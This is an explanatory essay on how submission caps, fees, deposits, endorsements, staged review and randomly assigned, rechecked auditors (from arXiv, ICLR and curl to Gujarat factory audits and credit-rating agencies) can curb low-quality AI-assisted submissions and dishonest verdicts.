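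Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected papers count toward the cap because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the author deletes before arXiv announces them do not. An older rule limits each person to three active submissions at a time. Moderators used to restrict unusually prolific submitters at their discretion, which was easier when there was an obvious limit to how many papers one person could write. arXiv calls the new cap a stopgap while it works out what that limit should be for people who use AI.

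arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, Times Higher Education reported. If submissions had kept to their previous trend of doubling in two years, or growing about 2.9% a month, it would have received about 41,500, so the cap had no visible effect on the total. But one month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen further without the cap.

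A limit of two papers per person would probably have a small effect, because 21,076 people can still submit 42,152 papers. If 25,000 people submit one paper a month, 4,000 submit two and 1,000 submit seven, the total is 40,000, and a monthly limit of two removes 5,000 of them, or 12.5%. If the number of submitters keeps growing at 2.9% a month, the total returns to 40,000 in about five months.

Even those 5,000 papers may not disappear. The limit counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so five colleagues who write together can still post ten papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap this way. Authors can also hold a paper back until the next month. Any cap per person also requires the site to identify which accounts belong to the same person, which is hard without proof of personhood.

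But the total may be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Other people's papers can therefore wait days or weeks. Suppose that in the example a moderator spends 30 minutes on each paper from the 1,000 most prolific submitters and 5 minutes on any other paper. Removing 5,000 of the prolific submitters' papers would cut the number of papers by only an eighth but save 40% of the moderators' time.

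### Caps that count every author

ICLR made its limits harder to avoid by counting co-authors. For the 2027 conference, nobody could appear on more than 20 papers. The organisers wrote that they could hardly imagine one person contributing meaningfully to so many, but they feared a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who often can't control which papers their supervisor joins. According to ICLR's explanation of the policy, fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 the year before. A limit that affects so few people can't reduce the total much, and the number of reviewed papers still more than doubled.

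A second limit affected more people. Each author could appear on only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors, meaning someone who had published at a major machine-learning venue. About 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author on its reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though the organisers say many were excellent. If authors were over either limit at the deadline, ICLR rejected their surplus papers at random, so they were better off choosing which ones to withdraw beforehand.

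This second limit makes a qualified co-author valuable, and the organisers admit that it gives established researchers a reason to offer their names for work they didn't do. The 20-paper cap is partly meant to contain this by limiting how many papers each of them can sponsor.

ICLR also requires authors to review. Anyone who is an author on three or more papers must review at least six, and every paper with a qualified author must have one who is registered to review at least three. At three reviews per paper, 20 papers need 60 reviews, but an author on all 20 is required to write only six. Co-authors may write some of the rest. Papers without a qualified author are exempt, so they add to the reviewing load without adding reviewers.

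The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has used a similar cap since September 2025. It accepts at most six applications per calendar year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Before the cap, one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. An application counts against every principal investigator named on it, and universities submit applications on their researchers' behalf, so false identities are of little use for getting around the cap. But the NIH also said that few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so its cap, like ICLR's, mostly removes extreme cases.

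*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates the effects of such limits. Its model is fitted to two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers, and it assumes three two-hour reviews per paper. Besides ICLR's rule for new authors, the paper tests two stricter limits. One allows a submission only if at least one of its authors has had a paper accepted before. The other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they consider their best.

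| Limit | Papers still submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 96% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

Only the limit of two saves much time. It also raises quality somewhat, because authors drop their weaker papers. The dropped papers were 0.34 standard deviations below average in quality, and the submitted ones 0.11 above. But prolific authors also dropped about 6% of the top papers. The result assumes that authors judge their own papers more reliably than a reviewer does. They know which experiments failed, but they are hardly impartial.

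The rules based on past acceptance mainly exclude newcomers, who make up 29% of the authors in the model. These rules don't improve selection in the simulation, because its newcomers are as able as everyone else and earlier acceptances depended heavily on luck. ICLR's figures suggest that assuming equal ability is too generous to newcomers, since papers without a qualified reviewer did much worse even when they received a full review. The simulation therefore probably understates how well ICLR's rule selects, but not how much it disadvantages people without a record.

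### Fees and deposits

Charging for submissions replaces some of the effort that AI has removed. If acceptance is worth *v* to an author whose chance of it is *p*, a fee *F* deters the author when *F* is greater than *p* × *v*. A deposit *D*, which the author gets back if the item is accepted, deters the author when

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *v*

Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to an author, who forfeits a $100 deposit if rejected. An author with a 2% chance of acceptance can expect to gain $20 and lose $98, and so does not submit. An author with a 40% chance can expect to gain $400 and lose $60, and so submits. Submitting is worthwhile above a chance of about 9%. An ordinary $100 fee would raise that threshold to 10%, but would cost the stronger author $100 instead of an average of $60.

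Deposits work less well when verdicts are unreliable. If overworked reviewers raise the weak author's chance of acceptance from 2% to 12%, the expected gain of $120 exceeds the expected loss of $88, and the deposit no longer deters the author from submitting. A conference such as ICLR, whose acceptances have become less accurate, would need a larger deposit than a conference with careful reviews. A curator that keeps forfeited deposits also earns money by rejecting good work, so it would be safer to give the money to reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on the verdict.

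Existing fees are too low to deter many people. The few leading economics journals that charge for submission have a median fee of $125, about 1% of what an acceptance is worth, so it deters only authors who think their chance of acceptance is below 1%. Deterring everyone with less than a 10% chance would take a fee of about $1,250. Fourie reports that a fee high enough to clear the queue would be well above anything journals charge today.

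A fee of $1,250 would start to favor authors with money. A professor with a research budget might not notice it, while a researcher in a poorer country might have to spend a month's salary. Fourie cites studies showing that authors from poorer countries and institutions already cluster in journals with lower charges. A journal could waive the fee for them, but paper mills could then look for authors who qualify for the waiver. And if a university pays its staff's fees, the fee doesn't deter the person who decides whether to submit.

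Waiting can discourage weak submissions too. *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013), by the economist Christopher Cotton, analyses both fees and slow decisions as ways for a journal to deter authors with little chance of acceptance. Fees and delays affect different people. A six-month wait matters more to a young researcher who needs a publication before a tenure decision than to a professor with a permanent job. Delay is also more wasteful than a fee, because the journal can spend a fee on reviewing, while the time authors and readers lose benefits nobody. Delay is probably a poor defence against mass production, since a paper mill with 200 manuscripts under review doesn't depend on any one of them.

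A curator can also put an author's access at risk instead of their money. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv now threatens authors with a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Careful authors lose nothing, and authors with little money risk no more than rich ones. But arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", so an author who checks the references and deletes the leftovers can still submit a worthless paper. A suspension also does little to deter someone who has no other papers to post.

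### Removing the reward at curl

A curator can also reduce the reward for an accepted submission instead of raising the cost of a rejected one. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet and is built into a vast number of devices, used to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 2% chance of being right, the report is worth $20 on average to its sender. That is too little to justify an hour's work but enough to justify spending $1 on AI.

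Maintainers do most of the work that such a report creates. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, finding out whether a plausible report is real takes most of the work of confirming it by hand. At curl, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for badly researched reports.

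By the spring, Stenberg was describing less junk but more reports overall, many of them very good. The O'Reilly essay is gloomier about open-source software in general and describes most AI-generated reports as worthless, but it also cites an article in The Register headlined "AI Slop Got Better, so Now Maintainers Have More Work".

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. People who sent guesses in the hope of $1,000 had less reason to continue, but AI models were also becoming much better at finding real flaws. The change in models better explains why the number of reports rose, since removing a reward should reduce it. Ending a bounty can also deter skilled people who search for flaws for a living, while those who want public credit still have a reason to report what they find.

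Better reports didn't solve curl's problem, because a real vulnerability has to be fixed and so takes more work than a false one. A journal can reject good papers for lack of space, but a maintainer who ignores a good security report leaves users exposed. Measures that discourage weak submissions do little to help a curator who lacks the time to handle the good ones.

### Who can find someone to vouch for them

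A curator can also have its existing members help judge newcomers. Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough for a new author to submit to arXiv. Gault reports that an established arXiv author now has to endorse the newcomer. An endorser may know whether someone is a serious researcher, which moderators can't easily tell from a manuscript. Endorsers also have some reason to be careful if a bad endorsement damages their own standing.

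Vouching can exclude serious people outside established groups, who may not know anyone who can endorse them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 newcomers are serious, and that half of these work alongside established authors. Suppose also that 90% of this well-connected half find an endorser, compared with 40% of the other half and 10% of the 700 who aren't serious. The site then admits 265 people, 74% of them serious, up from 30% without vouching. But it turns away 105 serious newcomers, 90 of whom are outsiders. The site's operators would see only the improvement, because they never see the papers that the excluded people would have posted.

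The O'Reilly essay predicts that curators will rely more on reputation as AI output grows, and warns that this will entrench people who are already well known. A programmer unknown in the community may find it hard to get a contribution accepted, however good it is. This would undo one of the main benefits of cheap production, which lets people without money or connections develop an idea.

Endorsements can also be sold. Brokers already sell authorship of papers and guaranteed publication, and an endorsement takes less work to provide than either. Vouching stops working once an attacker controls enough members, as Douceur argued about computer networks. An endorsement also mostly controls the first submission, and is little help in predicting whether an author who was serious last year will start generating two papers a month.

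### Keeping entry open and reading less

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei would rather let everyone submit and change how conferences spend reviewers' time. In their proposed "staged funnel", every paper gets a brief judgment from many people, and only the most promising get full reviews. For 1,000 submissions, it would work as follows:

1. An AI system checks whether each paper is clearly written and free of basic errors of reasoning. It returns 200 papers to their authors with a report.
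2. The AI drafts a short summary of each of the other 800 papers, stating the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
3. Every submission names one of its authors as a reader. Readers receive random sets of ten summaries and put each set in order from best to worst, which takes about an hour. Twenty readers rank each paper, making 1,600 sets in all.
4. The top 300 papers receive three full reviews each, at two hours a review. Reviewers check whether each paper delivers what its summary promises, and the conference accepts 245.

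The readers spend 1,600 hours on summaries and 1,800 on full reviews, or 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. This would save about 80,000 of 184,000 hours for the 30,709 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. In their study of ICLR's ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the 2027 conference would need 87 working years of reviewing, compared with 188 for its actual first round. These estimates seem to leave out the half hour authors spend correcting each summary, which would raise the NeurIPS total from 3.4 to 3.8 hours per submission.

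In the simulation, the funnel is also better at selecting papers. A paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% is accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the present system. The number of readers grows with the number of papers, and newcomers enter on the same terms as everyone else. However, most rejected authors get no written review, only the AI's report and their summary's average rank.

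No conference has run the whole process, and the largest untested assumption is that ranking a summary is as informative as one full review. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that if rankings were three times as noisy, the conference would still accept 85.8% of those strong papers. The ALMA observatory in Chile offers some precedent, since astronomers who apply for telescope time there rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Over more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed the same broad patterns as those of the expert panels they replaced. The precedent is limited because a paper's summary may conceal a flaw in the experiment, whereas a proposal is written to be judged on its promise.

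The simulation leaves out cheating. Readers whose own papers are competing could rank rivals low, although random sets and twenty readers per paper limit any one reader's influence. A conference could also have people rank only papers outside their own group of competitors. The AI check is the main defence against mass-produced papers, but nobody has tested it against them.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) also proposes keeping entry open but having people read less of each submission. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would judge from the brief whether the work was worthwhile, while AI systems reran the code and recalculated the statistics in the appendix. Kostakos offers no data and acknowledges the objection that reviewers might reward an attractive pitch. Requiring the appendix to pass these checks would catch calculation errors but not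 trivial results that are correct.

The staged funnel limits entry by requiring work. Each submission requires its authors to read for an average of 3.4 hours, which would discourage someone from sending 50 weak papers if people do the reading themselves. Many ICLR reviewers already seem to leave their reviews to AI, and ranking ten summaries is even easier to delegate. If authors did so, submitting would take almost no work and the rankings would lose much of their independence. By the formula given earlier for reviews, at the noise level in this simulation, quality would account for about 89% of the variation in average rankings from twenty independent readers. If all twenty used the same model and got the same answer, it would account for 29%, compared with 55% for three independent reviews today.

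## Changing who pays the curator and who checks it

Limiting submissions gives a curator less to read, but it doesn't give a dishonest curator a reason to be honest. The best evidence on how to create one comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

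Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years. The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
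- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

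Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the standard, but only about 56% did.

The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

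Factories in the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from more honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

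The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group affect the average. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

### Which part of the reform worked

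The experiment introduced the changes as a package, and it had too few factories to test each part separately. Two comparisons give some clues about which parts mattered, though neither was randomised. Auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Repeat measurements may also have helped on their own. Late in the experiment, the researchers had engineers repeat some readings at factories under the old system too, and auditors whose clients had just received such a visit became more accurate.

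The parts probably depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. At the old price, even a randomly assigned auditor couldn't have afforded to do the work. A journal or rating agency that copied only one part shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false verdicts.

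Italy provides better evidence on random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. From 2012, the national government drew auditors by lot as existing terms ended, at different times in different towns. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with those that had not yet switched. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly because they collected more property tax.

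These results measure towns' finances, not auditors' honesty. But the effects were larger where the previous auditor could still have hoped for reappointment, as we would expect if that hope had made auditors lenient. According to a later summary by Vannutelli, they were also larger when the new auditor had more expertise, so choosing by lot has a drawback if it replaces a knowledgeable auditor with a less knowledgeable one. In 2019, large towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

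Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now chooses the auditors and factories pay a fixed price. The non-profit organisation 3ie, which supported the experiment, says academic experts recheck the auditors' work. It partly credits unusual local conditions, since even the factories and auditors agreed that the old system was failing. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment.

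### Four reforms for rating agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, American officials considered similar changes for credit-rating agencies, whose issuer-pays model had rewarded them for approving weak securities.

**Fees paid before the rating.** In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three big rating agencies that issuers would pay for the initial analysis whatever its result. The agreement reportedly covered only complex products such as mortgage securities and lasted three years. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, upfront fees remove the agency's reason to inflate a rating. But an issuer can still hide a bad rating and ask another agency, and in practice an agency may still want to please a bank that will bring it more deals.

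Upfront fees also weaken the incentive to work carefully. If nobody can observe how much care an agency takes, it does as little as possible once it has been paid. Issuers foresee this and stop buying ratings. In the model, having no ratings could still be better than having inflated ones, but it is worse than having honest ones, so Bolton and colleagues want regulators to enforce minimum standards for the agencies' methods. A journal that charged for submission instead of publication would likewise earn nothing extra by accepting weak papers, but it could keep the fee and barely read the submissions.

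**Compulsory publication of every rating** stops issuers from hiding bad ones and, together with upfront fees, produces the best possible outcome in the model. But a bank could still ask an agency informally what rating to expect before ordering one. Issuers would also buy fewer ratings, since a second one would be worth less to them.

Journals could similarly require authors to submit any earlier reviews with their papers. That would help most where reviews are reliable. At ICLR, different reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers accepted for 2027, so passing on the reviews from an unlucky rejection could harm a good paper's chances elsewhere.

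**Assignment by a third party.** If someone else chooses the agency, an issuer can't reward a lenient agency with more business or look for a more lenient one. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), all agencies report truthfully when a third party pays them. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study third-party assignment for complex products. The SEC's December 2012 report set out three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them, according to the law firm Orrick.

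Random assignment doesn't make an agency careful, because the agency gets work however well it performs. The Gujarat experiment addressed this by repeating measurements and paying for accuracy. Random assignment also gives people a reason to influence whoever runs the lottery, which is a good reason to have software that outsiders can inspect make the selection.

If investors pay credit rating agencies, issuers lose their financial hold over them, but investors can again copy ratings without paying. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies and finds that this free-riding helps stop investor-paid ratings from taking over the market, even though they are more accurate in the model.

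Some investors also want high ratings, including the life insurers that buy private ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This would suit investors who want a high return but whose regulators require a good rating.

### Whether investor-paid ratings are better

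Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did, which makes it possible to test whether ratings depend on who pays for them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, when S&P's rose to match them. The average rise was only a fifth of a rating category, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

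Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since the old ones may have been too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. Higher ratings and better predictions are compatible if charging issuers gave agencies a reason to be generous as well as better information.

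More recent comparisons don't show that either payment model is always better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares the corporate bond ratings of S&P and Fitch, which charge issuers, with those of Egan-Jones, which charges investors. It reports that S&P's ratings are stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's are more lenient and no more accurate.

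An investor-paid agency may still be a useful check on the others. Xia (2014) found in the *Journal of Financial Economics* that S&P's ratings became more responsive to a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same company. By contrast, ratings had become less accurate when Fitch gained market share. Xia's explanation is that S&P worried more about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with Egan-Jones's. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked ones whose ratings were about to become more informative anyway.

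### When penalties make a curator too cautious

Regulators also tried to give the agencies stronger reasons to avoid bad ratings. The SEC banned them from selling advice related to their ratings and made them disclose their track records. The Dodd-Frank Act greatly increased their legal liability.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the Act. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that fears punishment for approving a bad bond can protect itself by marking down good ones. An editor with the same fear can reject anything unusual. Gujarat's accuracy bonus was better designed in this respect, because it rewarded auditors for matching the repeat measurement, not for reporting high pollution.

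### Why some certifiers stay reliable when clients pay

Some certifiers have good records even though the companies they judge pay them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the product-safety tester, began in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who lost money when a dangerous product started a fire. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. But insurers and courts can still investigate when a faulty heater causes a fire, and UL's inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that products still match the samples it tested.

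Kosher agencies certify that food meets Jewish dietary law. Food companies pay them, and shoppers can't taste whether a product is kosher. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton attributes the agencies' reliability partly to a core of observant consumers who watch for mistakes, and partly to the agencies' dependence on one another. An agency that certifies a cake may rely on another agency's approval of the flavouring, so a careless agency puts the others' certifications at risk. Those agencies can refuse to accept its approvals, which makes it less useful to its own clients.

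Journals depend on one another in a similar way, because new papers build on old ones, but they rarely refuse papers that cite a careless journal. Databases such as Scopus come closer to such a penalty when they drop a journal, though by then it may have published many bad papers.

### Rechecking a sample of verdicts

For many content curators, no event like a fire or a bond default exposes their mistakes. Rechecking a random sample of their verdicts can partly make up for this, but only where a second inspector can establish something the first should have known.

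| Curator | What a second inspector could check | What would remain disputed | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal | Data, code and cited sources | Whether the result matters | Research funders |
| Hotel-review site | Whether the reviewer stayed there | Whether the opinion is fair | A levy on review sites |
| Rater of news websites | Whether a site corrected its errors | Whether the criteria are fair | Subscribers |
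| History forum | Whether an answer's sources support it | How thorough an answer should be | The site's owner |

Suppose a paper mill offers an editor $1,000 to approve a bad paper. Independent reviewers recheck a random 5% of the editor's approvals and always recognise a bad paper, but nobody else would find out. If the penalty is $2,000, the editor's expected loss is $100, so taking the bribe still gains $900 on average. Raising the penalty to $30,000 makes the expected loss $1,500, so the editor would lose $500 on average by taking the bribe.

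At a 5% recheck rate, the penalty must therefore be more than 20 times the bribe, or 40 times if the reviewers recognise only half of the bad papers. The threshold is the same for an editor who plans to take bribes until caught, because that editor sells an average of 20 approvals, for $20,000 in total, before a recheck exposes one.

An unpaid editor may have much less than $20,000 to lose. If losing the position and some reputation is as bad as losing $5,000, the journal would have to recheck 20% of approvals, the same share as in Gujarat. Cheap rechecks deter well-paid staff more than they deter volunteers.

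Large penalties also hurt honest editors. If 5% of approvals are rechecked and each error found carries a $30,000 penalty, an editor who approves 100 papers a year and is wrong about 10 of them would lose an average of $15,000 a year. Sensible people would resign or become too cautious, as the rating agencies did after Dodd-Frank.

A journal could instead punish only a pattern of bad approvals. Suppose reviewers would overturn 20% of an honest editor's approvals and 35% of a corrupt one's. If the journal rechecks 20 approvals per editor and investigates anyone with at least eight overturned, it will investigate about 40% of corrupt editors and 3% of honest ones. But if it rechecks 5% of approvals, an editor has to approve 400 papers before 20 have been rechecked, and editors at *PLOS ONE* had accepted an average of about 15 each. It would be better to recheck a larger share of approvals by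 editors with suspicious records, while keeping some random checks so that every editor risks being caught.

Journals could also assign papers at random among editors qualified to judge them. This would have made it harder for the group of *PLOS ONE* editors to send most of their papers to one another, and it needs no extra reviewers. Choosing only among qualified editors would limit the loss of expertise that seems to have mattered in Italy, though a small field may have only two or three.

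Rechecking takes time from the same scarce experts. For ICLR's 2027 conference, repeating the first round for 5% of papers would have added about nine working years to the 188 that reviewers already spent. But rechecking may not always have to continue at the same rate. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that Brazilian towns the government had chosen at random for audits provided the same services with fewer staff and hired more on merit, and that these improvements lasted four to five years.

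The people who recheck verdicts also need to be independent. A journal that pays for its own rechecks may prefer an inspector who finds little. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements could never audit the factories they measured, so they had no future clients to please. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and inspectors might start to collude over a longer period.

A government could pay for rechecks, but officials who control the budget could threaten to cut it after a verdict they dislike. Funders could reduce this risk by committing money to a common pool for several years and letting someone else choose the inspectors.
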